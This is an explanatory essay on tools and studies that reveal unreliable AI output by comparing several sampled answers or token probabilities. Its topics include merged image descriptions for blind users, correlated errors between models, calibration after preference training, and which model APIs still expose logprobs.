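Someone who reads several answers side by side has to find the differences, remember them and judge which ones matter. Software can merge the answers into one text that marks where they differ, so the reader only has to judge which differences matter. This should help most when people can't easily check an answer, as when a blind person asks an AI model to describe a photo.

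### Nine descriptions of one picture

Models that accept images make fluent mistakes too. They may read 6 mg on a medicine label as 8 mg, or describe a family picture when the frame is empty. Some blind people already put a photo through several apps and compare the results, which takes time. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that makes the comparison for them.

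The tool prompts GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro three times each to describe the picture. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then splits the nine descriptions into single facts, groups the facts that concern the same thing, and joins conflicting versions with "or". One merged description includes a coffee table with a "marble (56%) or glass (33%) or wood (11%) top". Users can replace the percentages with counts for each model, such as "3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Gemini", or with phrases such as "poorly supported". They can also turn these labels off.

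A final step condenses the merged text into a summary of agreements, disagreements and unique mentions. For a photo of a room, the agreements included framed pictures on the wall. The disagreements included the main piece of furniture, which was a bed in Claude's answer and an armchair or couch in Gemini's. The unique mentions included a hanging tassel, which appeared only in Gemini's answer.

The merging can also go wrong. That summary lists the room's traditional style both as a point of agreement and as something only Claude noted. The model is also instructed to list only the most common version of each agreed fact, so small differences can disappear. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the merging introduces mistakes. Users can still open the nine original descriptions, but the tool is meant to save them from having to read them all.

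### What blind readers objected to

Nine of the 15 participants were totally blind, and the other six could perceive some light. Each participant went through nine pictures, three with a single description, three with a list of all nine descriptions, and three with the merged text and summary. They had up to four minutes per picture to point out anything unreliable, meaning a probable mistake, a claim that nobody could verify from the picture, or an opinion. The researchers then checked each objection against the picture.

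| | One description | List of nine | Merged text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Rated reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Objections in total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| – to incorrect claims | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| – to claims the picture can't settle | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| – to sound claims | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| – to opinions | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| – irrelevant remarks | 0 | 3 | 1 |

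People raised significantly more objections when shown nine descriptions, either as a list or merged into one text, than when shown a single one. The number of objections did not differ significantly between the list and the merged text, but the merged text lowered reliability ratings further.

Nearly all the objections to multiple descriptions were based on differences between them (97 of 101 with the list and 112 of 118 with the merged text). People with a single description had no other description to compare it with. They complained most often about a lack of detail, which is a weak indicator of error. One participant thought the description of a chart was very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors.

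A difference between answers can also show people what to check. One participant pointed out that if one model called a bottle square and another called it round, he could check the shape by holding it.

### Did people really find 4.9 times as many errors?

Chen and colleagues report that people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with their display. That figure compares all 118 objections people raised with the display to all 24 they raised without it, including mistaken and irrelevant ones.

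The extra objections were mostly justified. Excluding opinions and irrelevant remarks, 18 of 23 objections were right with a single description (78%), 69 of 86 with the list (80%) and 91 of 104 with the merged text (88%). Justified objections still increased about fivefold from the single description to the merged text, and ninefold for incorrect claims alone.

But nine descriptions also contain more errors to find than one. People made 0.40 justified objections per picture with one description and 2.02 with the merged text. If a single description had 3 unreliable claims and the nine together had 15 different ones, people would have found about 13% of them in both cases. The paper doesn't give the number of unreliable claims in each display, so the actual percentages are unknown.

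Readers are also more likely to be right when they object to a contradiction. If the merged text says a table top is "marble or glass or wood", at least two of the materials are probably wrong, and a reader can say so without knowing anything about the table. A reader who sees only "marble" has to doubt that particular word.

A reader can know that one version is wrong without knowing which one is right. Each picture in the study came with a practical question, such as which way to turn a washing machine's dial for a heavy load. The researchers didn't test whether participants could answer these questions correctly, so the study doesn't show that the merged text helped people understand the pictures more accurately.

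Finally, the researchers deliberately chose hard pictures. Three showed a map, a graph and a control panel, which models often misread. Three were poor-quality photos, and three raised questions of taste, such as whether an outfit matched. With easier pictures, models would make fewer mistakes but would still choose different details to mention. If justified objections to the merged text fell by 90% and people still objected to as many sound claims, only about 9 of 22 objections would be justified.

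The lower reliability ratings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Less trust was probably appropriate for these pictures, but without easy pictures for comparison, we can't tell whether people would have trusted good descriptions more than bad ones. In the Nobel study, conflicting passages made readers doubt right and wrong answers about equally.

### What a percentage of support leaves out

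One participant objected to a correct claim about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. But the map showed dozens of numbers, and each description covered only some. The merged text encourages this mistake because its percentages don't distinguish between descriptions that contradict a claim and those that omit it.

The description with the coffee table also mentions a television "(33%)". The paper's per-model counts show that the two 33% figures arose differently.

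| | Descriptions that support it | That contradict it | That don't mention it | Percentage shown | Support among those that mention the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble top | 5 | 4 | 0 | 56% | 56% |
| Glass top | 3 | 6 | 0 | 33% | 33% |
| Wood top | 1 | 8 | 0 | 11% | 11% |
| Television | 3 | 0 | 6 | 33% | 100% |

Six descriptions contradict the glass top, but none contradicts the television. Omission is some evidence of error, since most descriptions would probably mention a large television in the middle of the picture. But it is much weaker evidence than a contradiction, as the eyewitness study by Krix and colleagues also found.

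The verbal labels work better in this example, with "poorly supported" for the glass top and "moderately supported" for the television. But a reader who sees only the labels can't tell that three descriptions mention the television and six don't.

Counts for each model also show how much of the disagreement is between models, which percentages don't. The word "glass" appeared in all three of Claude's descriptions and "marble" in all three of GPT-4o's, so most of the disagreement was between models. Five participants liked these counts best, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator and two chose the verbal labels. One participant complained that the counts were tiring to hear repeatedly from a screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud.

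Merging can also create combinations that appear in none of the original answers. The shelf in the example has books and a television, but the books came only from GPT-4o's answer and the television only from Gemini's. This is harmless because a shelf can hold both, but merging could mislead readers when facts depend on each other. If one answer has a bedroom with a bed and another has a living room with a couch, merging them into "a bedroom or living room" with "a bed or couch" hides which furniture belongs to which room.

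### Checking a biography against twenty others

*RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier interface that keeps one answer as the main text and compares each of its claims with other answers to the same prompt. The interface distinguishes answers that contradict a claim from answers that don't mention it.

The researchers first watched five people use OpenAI's playground to check facts in generated text. Four looked at the token probabilities, but they knew that a low probability might only reflect a choice between wordings such as "footballer" and "football player". All five also generated more answers but found them hard to compare. One said that even with ten answers, he would pick three at random to read.

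To make this comparison, RELIC uses a language model to split the main answer into claims, such as "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish", and turn each into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?" A second model looks for the answer in every other sample. A third model groups answers with the same meaning and determines whether each group supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. If the claim is that Hernández is Spanish, "Portuguese" contradicts it, while "European" is neutral. Semantic entropy with mutual implication would only treat both as different in meaning from "Spanish".

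A small bar appears above each important word. The blue part represents samples that support the word, the orange part those that contradict it, and the empty part those in which the software found no answer. Clicking the bar lists the alternatives and how many samples gave each, with links to the sentences they came from. Readers can also select any phrase to have it checked, or edit the text and see how the bars change.

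Ten people used RELIC to correct a biography of Don Featherstone, who created the pink plastic flamingo. They rated its ease of use 5.7 out of 7 and their confidence while using it 4.6. All said they would never deliberately compare repeated answers in an ordinary chatbot, but they often looked at the other samples in RELIC. The researchers describe the tool as helping people verify text, but the experiment had no comparison group, and the paper doesn't report how many errors people caught or missed.

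Participants drew different conclusions even when contradictions and omissions were marked separately. One would remove any claim missing from most samples, while another would keep minor details that no sample contradicted.

Some merged texts made doubtful claims vaguer, changing "2007" to "2000s" because the dates in the other answers all fell after 2000. Vague wording had worked well in the study by Do and Geyer, but those researchers made sure that every vague statement was true. Here, the same model produced both the doubtful date and the alternatives, so the correct date could fall outside their range.

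Users can also start editing just to make the text match the model's samples. One person said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." A blue bar shows only that the new wording agrees with the other samples. If most samples share a mistake, editing until the bars are blue will put that mistake into the text.

Cheng and colleagues separately tested how well the support for a claim predicts whether it is true. They used 338 biographies by two older models, InstructGPT and ChatGPT, with 20 further samples for each.

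| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Average support for true claims | 56% | 63% |
| Average support for false claims | 16% | 28% |

True claims had much more support than false ones, but on average about four in ten samples did not support a given true claim. The score counts omissions as a lack of support, and a biography can't include every true fact. For InstructGPT, three extra samples were enough to reach an AUROC above 0.80, and further samples helped less and less.

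The researchers also hand-checked the 300 claims with the most support among those the dataset had labelled false, and found that 172 were actually true. Most of the other 128 were real errors, such as giving a man's home town as Nashville instead of the smaller Ripley, Tennessee, but some were only vague. Strong support was therefore a better sign of truth than the original labels suggested, though it didn't rule out a mistake.

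RELIC also leaves readers to decide which of many doubtful claims to check first, as Mei and colleagues point out. Their own tool, U-Lens, ranks the claims for this reason.

### Why 56% support isn't a 56% chance

"Marble (56%)" means only that marble appeared in five of nine descriptions, but a reader could easily take it to mean a 56% chance that the table top is marble.

The nine descriptions are also not nine independent witnesses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The models often made mistakes on the same items. Kohli estimated how many independent votes they were worth with the formula

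$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where $k$ is the number of models and $r$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

The image tool uses only three models, and repeated runs of one model probably share even more errors than different models do. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between runs of the same model and 0.4 between different models. The average over all 36 pairs is then 0.5, so the nine descriptions count as only 1.8 independent votes. These correlations are invented, and nobody seems to have measured them for image descriptions.

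The same level of agreement between samples can also correspond to different error rates in different models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people each sampled models 50 times per question, on questions that included graduate-level multiple-choice science. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the answer was wrong 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it was told to reason step by step. In a smaller test with ten samples per question, the error rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A few of the questions may have had faulty answer keys, which would make these error rates too high.

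Using models from different companies helps only partly. On 15 of the science questions, both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were wrong, and on 10 of these they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. These were hard questions with fixed options, so the rates won't carry over to photos, but models can make the same mistake on photos too. If a blurred 6 looks like an 8, all three models may read it as an 8, and the summary will then list the wrong dose under agreements. One of the blind participants said she felt "pretty secure" about the facts listed there.

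### Drawing many outputs as one graph

Software can also merge answers into a graph. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool for people who want to know how much a model's answers vary. GROVE draws the answers as lines running left to right through a network of words. The lines meet where answers share a word and separate where they differ. Words that occur in more answers appear larger. Users can also read the original answers in a list beside the graph.

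The software decides which words to merge by measuring how similar their embeddings are. It subtracts 0.05 from the similarity for each position of difference between the words' places in their answers, and normally merges them if the result is above 0.5. Two words with a similarity of 0.7 would merge if their positions differed by two (0.6) but not if they differed by six (0.4). This keeps the graph tidy, but the software might also merge "Canberra" and "Sydney", which an error display should keep separate.

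Merging shared words can also suggest combinations that no answer contained. Suppose one answer is "Ada, a botanist, died in 1875" and another is "Ruth, a botanist, died in 1910". If the lines meet at "a botanist, died in", a reader can follow a path from Ada to 1910, although no answer gave that date for her. GROVE therefore draws each answer as one continuous line, so users can see which sequences the model produced.

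In three online experiments, Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain list. The answers were descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game.

| Task | Participants | More accurate display |
|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of answers is more varied | 47 | Graph, by 12 points |
| Answer detailed questions about one set | 44 | List, by 6 points |
| Find specific differences between the answers to two prompts | 40 | List, by 10 points |

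All three differences were statistically significant, although some participants ran out of time and dropped out of the first two comparisons. Participants in all three experiments thought the graph was better for understanding the range of answers, but they did better with the list on the detailed tasks.

The experiments don't show whether the graph helps people find factual errors, because answers about an invented monster can't contain any. Finding errors usually depends on details, such as which answer gives which date, and the list was better for details. A slider that fades rare words makes the graph easier to read, but it could also fade the one answer that disagrees with the rest.

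By contrast, 13 of the 15 blind participants in the study by Chen and colleagues found lists too much to process. A screen reader presents text in sequence, so they had to remember nine long descriptions to compare them, while sighted people can look back and forth between short answers. Eleven of the 15 ranked the summary of agreements and disagreements first.

GROVE also works best with short answers that share a structure. Reif and colleagues show that the graph becomes unreadable for long stories that diverge early, and the same could happen with biographies or detailed image descriptions. They suggest using the graph to see the overall pattern and the list to check details. Most participants liked the idea of having both, but none of the three experiments tested them together.

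## Errors the signals miss, and models that withhold token probabilities

If three models all read a blurred 6 as an 8, merging their answers won't reveal the mistake. Any display based on token probabilities or repeated answers has this weakness, because it can flag an error only if the model gave some real probability to a different answer. A newer, practical problem is that developers can no longer get token probabilities from several leading models.

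### Ten samples of the same mistake

If a model gives a particular false answer with probability $p$ each time someone asks, the chance that $n$ independent samples all give that answer is $p^n$.

| Probability of the false answer | All 3 samples repeat it | All 10 samples repeat it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% | 6 |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 29 |
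| 99% | 97% | 90% | 299 |

If a model gives the same false answer 60% of the time, ten samples will almost always include a different one. At 90%, all ten samples give the false answer about a third of the time, and when a different answer does appear, it may not help much. A typical set would then contain nine false answers and one other, for a semantic entropy of 0.33. The radiology software described earlier withheld answers only above 0.69, so it would show this one. A reader who learns that nine of ten answers named Sydney also has a fair reason to believe that Sydney is the capital. Taking more samples doesn't change this, because the share of false answers settles at 90%.

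Highlights based on token probability do no better. The highest cut-off in the user studies was 69%, used with Codex, and even that would leave a false word with a probability of 90% unmarked.

So a good deal depends on how many errors have probabilities this high.

### Certain errors on questions a model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions that a model could answer. They collected trivia questions that the model got right in all of six attempts, then put them in two different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few deliberate spelling mistakes. The model now answered some of the questions incorrectly.

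Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely candidates for that token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off $T^*$ that best separated right answers from wrong ones:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \big(\text{wrong answers with certainty above } t \;+\; \text{right answers with certainty below } t\big)$$

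An error counted as certain if the model's certainty was above a cut-off. The cut-off was set using equal numbers of right and wrong answers, because otherwise the more numerous right answers would have lowered it, and more errors would have counted as certain.

Between 10% and 40% of the errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the setting and the measure. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The one larger model, with 27 billion, had at least as much certainty in its errors as the smaller model from the same family.

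For the basic version of Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, an answer's probability only had to exceed 0.5 to count as "certain", and about 20% of errors did so. Ten samples would all repeat an answer with a probability of 0.55 only 0.3% of the time, so sampling would expose many of these errors. The version of Mistral trained as an assistant is more worrying, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. If the first token determines the answer, ten samples would all repeat such an error at least 35% of the time.

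The certain errors weren't random slips either. When Simhi and colleagues compared the two settings, they found that the certain errors overlapped by 7% to 36%, compared with 2% to 13% for randomly chosen sets of errors of the same size. (Overlap here means the share of questions on either list that are on both.)

These rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers wanted settings that would provoke errors and left out every case where the model had learned something false. I expect confident errors to be most common in those cases, though the study provides no evidence on this.

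The design suggests a possible remedy. The models had answered the plain questions correctly, so software that rephrased a question instead of repeating it word for word might get the right answer and reveal that the answers conflict. Rephrasing wouldn't help where the model has learned something false.

### How often current models repeat a mistake

Newer and much stronger models still contradict themselves. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as one asking how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 groups of four closely related versions, and each model answered every prompt six times.

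The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of getting all four versions in a group right four times each, or 16 right answers in a row, averaged 86%. If errors were independent, an average accuracy of 96.9% would make that chance about 60%. The actual figure is higher because each model's errors are concentrated on a few prompts that it keeps getting wrong.

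The published scores allow a rough estimate of how well disagreement would work as a warning. Suppose the software shows the model's first answer, samples three more, and warns the reader if the four include both right and wrong answers. Let $a$ be the chance that one answer is right, $b$ the chance that at least one of four is right, and $c$ the chance that all four are. The chance that the first answer is wrong and the software warns about it is $b-a$, and the chance that it is right and the software warns about it is $a-c$.

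| | Wrong on a single try | Errors that get a warning | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | about 5% | about 25% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 34% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 38% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 32% | 44% |

For four of these models, an answer with a warning is ten to sixteen times as likely to be wrong as an average answer, which makes the warning useful, especially since errors are so rare. But the warnings would miss around two thirds of the errors, because on those prompts the model fails all four times. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate of the five, repeats nearly all of its mistakes. Its row is based on the equivalent of about a dozen failed prompts, so its exact percentages are unreliable.

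The estimates are probably too low, since four wrong answers can also differ from one another. Kelly and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but 40% of the failures they examined were near misses, such as a count that was off by one, and a model that miscounts may not make the same mistake each time. However, they kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were mistakes in visual perception, so the results may differ for questions of fact.

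When they answered incorrectly, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Nobody counted the hedges in correct answers, so it isn't clear that a hedge from a Claude model means an error is more likely.

### What later training does to the probabilities

A language model first learns by predicting existing text. The penalty in this training is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next, which encourages good calibration. Developers then train the model to be a helpful assistant, often by having people or another model rate its answers and making highly rated ones more likely. A common version of this preference training also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The ideal result is

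$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the rating of answer $y$ and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Nothing in this formula makes the new probability match how often the answer is true.

Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as Australia's capital 60% of the time, or at odds of 3 to 2. If raters who don't know the answer prefer the wording of its Sydney answers, training on their ratings might multiply those odds by six, to 9 to 1, or 90%. This training adds no information about Australia's capital, but it raises the chance that ten samples all name Sydney from under 1% to 35%.

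The two versions of Mistral are consistent with this pattern: about a fifth of errors were above 0.5 in one and above 0.9 in the other. Simhi and colleagues found similar results for Llama and Gemma models, and note that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) had already described poorer calibration after this kind of training.

A model can become less well calibrated and still tend to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, as Terranova and colleagues found. Suppose training raises the probability of a typical wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.9 and that of a typical right answer from 0.7 to 0.98. A display with a fixed cut-off, such as the 50% used in the car study, would stop marking the errors, but it would still mark them if the cut-off were raised to 95%. Sampling separates probabilities this high less reliably. Ten samples all agree 35% of the time when the answer's probability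 is 0.9 and 82% of the time when it is 0.98, so unanimity alone often can't distinguish the two.

### A probability that comes after the reasoning

Reasoning models complicate the meaning of a token probability further. The probability of an answer's final token depends on all the text before it, including the reasoning. To find out how likely the model was to give that answer at all, one would have to average over every line of reasoning $r$ it might have followed:

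$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia reasons its way to Sydney in 60% of runs and to Canberra in the other 40%. Once it has written "so the capital must be Sydney", the word "Sydney" in the final answer may get a probability of 99%, and a highlighter that checks only the final answer would leave it unmarked. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the model follows, and the software can detect it by sampling both the reasoning and the answer several more times.

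Models don't always give the answer their reasoning reaches, though. Kelly and colleagues found 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by the smallest models. In 42 of the failures, the model worked out the correct result and then gave a different final answer. A low token probability might well mark that kind of error, but the study didn't record token probabilities.

Longer reasoning also makes models more consistent, at least on symbolic tasks. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 right answers in a row rose from 55% with little reasoning to 98% with a lot. On visual tasks it rose only from 67% to 70%. A plausible explanation is that when a model misreads a picture at the start, all its later reasoning depends on that misreading. Sampling would then expose the error only if the model sometimes reads the picture differently.

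### Asking a different model

A second model often makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on two large collections of test results. When both models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in data from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and 60% in data from HELM, a set of benchmarks. The HELM questions had three wrong options each, so models choosing among them at random would have matched 33% of the time.

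Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture or a similar size, matched more often. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they had little else in common. If a developer picks two excellent models to check each other, their answers may therefore be less independent than the developer would expect from the models' names.

In Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, all four got the same 6 of the 46 science questions wrong. They were also confident in these wrong answers. Ding reports that average confidence, measured by agreement between samples, was about 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.78 for the Claude models. The sample is small, and the result of at least one of the pairwise comparisons could be due to chance.

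Some of this matching may come from the test format. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, examined whether 24 models tended to get the same questions right or wrong for reasons other than overall skill. The largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which stayed with the letter when Ali reordered the options. This pattern depended on one tiny model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a marginal pattern remained after correcting for guesses. If two models lean towards "C" when unsure, they will give some of the same wrong answers without having learned the same falsehood. Ding allowed for such preferences, but the 33% baseline for the HELM data doesn't account for them.

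Letters can't explain the matching failures in *Humanity's First Exam*. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that version and 11 in total on the other three. The reviewers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic, so something about the one they failed most misled models from every developer.

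Still, models share only some of their errors, so disagreement between them can reveal others. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, both are wrong on 50 of these, and they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those 50, as in the HELM data. The second model then repeats 30 of the first one's errors and disagrees with the other 70, as well as with 50 correct answers. A warning on every disagreement would catch 70% of the first model's errors, and 58% of the warnings would flag a real error by that model.

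The warnings are less reliable for the best model available, because any model it is compared with is worse. If the first model is wrong on only 30 questions, the second on 100, and both on 15, the warnings still catch 70% of errors (21 of 30). But there are now 85 false alarms, and only one warning in five is correct, because the weaker model is usually the one that is wrong. Apart from the 60%, these numbers are invented, and the balance between errors caught and false alarms will depend on the pair of models and the questions.

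### Disagreement without error

Models can also disagree when none of them has made a clear mistake. Social scientists increasingly use language models to sort thousands of texts into categories, for example by whether a speech uses moral language. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated such a task from each of 14 published political science studies. Thirteen models and three people labelled 100 texts per study, following the same written rules.

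For each text, they measured how much the models disagreed with

$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of models that answered yes. This is the chance that two models drawn at random, with the same one allowed twice, give different answers. It is 0 if all 13 agree, 0.14 if one dissents, 0.26 if two do, and at most 0.5.

| Average disagreement between models | The three people agreed | The three people disagreed |
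|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which people agreed more overall | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Tasks on which people agreed less overall | 0.085 | 0.239 |

The models disagreed about three times as often on texts where the people disagreed as on texts where the people agreed. Disagreement between models was therefore partly a sign that the text or the rules were unclear.

Hard texts could produce the same pattern without being ambiguous, because people make mistakes too. Better evidence of ambiguity comes from one task whose rules were rewritten with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement between the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people under the new rules, though two small older ones did worse with the longer instructions. If the disagreement had come only from carelessness or lack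 of ability, clearer rules should have made much less difference.

The three people were the researchers themselves, who deliberately did no practice coding and didn't discuss difficult cases. They had also drafted the rules with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. A trained team with better rules might have disagreed less from the start, and fewer texts would then have looked ambiguous.

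A highlight labelled "possibly wrong" can therefore lead a chatbot user to look for an error that doesn't exist. If they asked whether a speech was emotional and the models disagreed, they need to decide what they mean by "emotional". Nakamura and colleagues propose a similar use of disagreement, in which researchers read the texts that divide the models, use them to improve the rules, and repeat this until clearer rules no longer help. They also found that running a single model repeatedly can reveal ambiguity, though how well this works varies.

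A display could do something similar by showing the competing answers and prompting the user to choose the reading they intended. But it would have to distinguish an unclear question from a gap in the model's knowledge, and the amount of disagreement is the same in both cases.

### Which models still return token probabilities

Developers usually reach a commercial model through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. They can build a display from token probabilities only if the API returns them, and in late 2026 the APIs for the leading American models mostly don't.

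| Models | Token probabilities | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI's documentation |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Not while reasoning is on | OpenAI's documentation |
| Claude, through the interface for OpenAI software | No | Anthropic's documentation |
| Gemini 3 series | No | Reply on Google's developer forum |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user | Post on Google's developer forum |

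OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the lack of logprobs among the changes to consider when moving to GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers across the wider family to remove requests for logprobs whenever reasoning is on. Reasoning is always on in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. Developers can switch it off in the other three models, which implies that those models can still return logprobs. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2.

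Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models use Claude. The interface ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves the logprobs field in the reply empty.

In July 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's cloud platform as a way to build more reliable applications. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that the feature had suddenly stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1, and one had lost it on Gemini 2.5 as well. In another thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported that logprobs still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked whether their absence from the newer models was a bug. The reply, which doesn't mention Gemini 4, was that the change was intended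 and that Gemini 3 models no longer return logprobs. Google Cloud's official page, *Content generation parameters*, warns only that the available settings may differ between models.

None of the three companies gives a reason in these places. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user points out that OpenAI's reasoning models have lacked logprobs since the first, o1-preview, and suspects that the company wanted to hide information about its models. The user is guessing, but token probabilities do make it easier for a competitor to train a copy of a model. A more innocent explanation is that the probability of a final answer is less informative when the model has reasoned before giving it.

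Developers who still want the probabilities can switch reasoning off where the model allows it, or use an older model, as Spatharioti and colleagues did in the car study. Either choice can mean more errors for users to spot. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash's score for 16 right answers in a row was 8% with reasoning at its minimum, compared with 45% at high effort.

Open models are the better option for token highlights, because anyone who runs the model can read every probability it computes. An open model can also score text that a closed model wrote. Its probabilities would measure how predictable the text is to the open model, which differs from the closed model's own uncertainty. That difference might help expose confident errors, as it probably did with the planted errors in the translation study. But if both models learned the same false claim, the open model would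 give it a high probability too.

Developers can still measure disagreement between sampled answers without logprobs, because the counting version of semantic entropy uses only the text of the answers. They have less control over temperature, since OpenAI doesn't accept a custom value while reasoning is on and newer Claude models reject any value below 1. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, so this shouldn't do much harm. Anthropic's compatibility interface also returns only one answer per request, so ten samples take ten requests.
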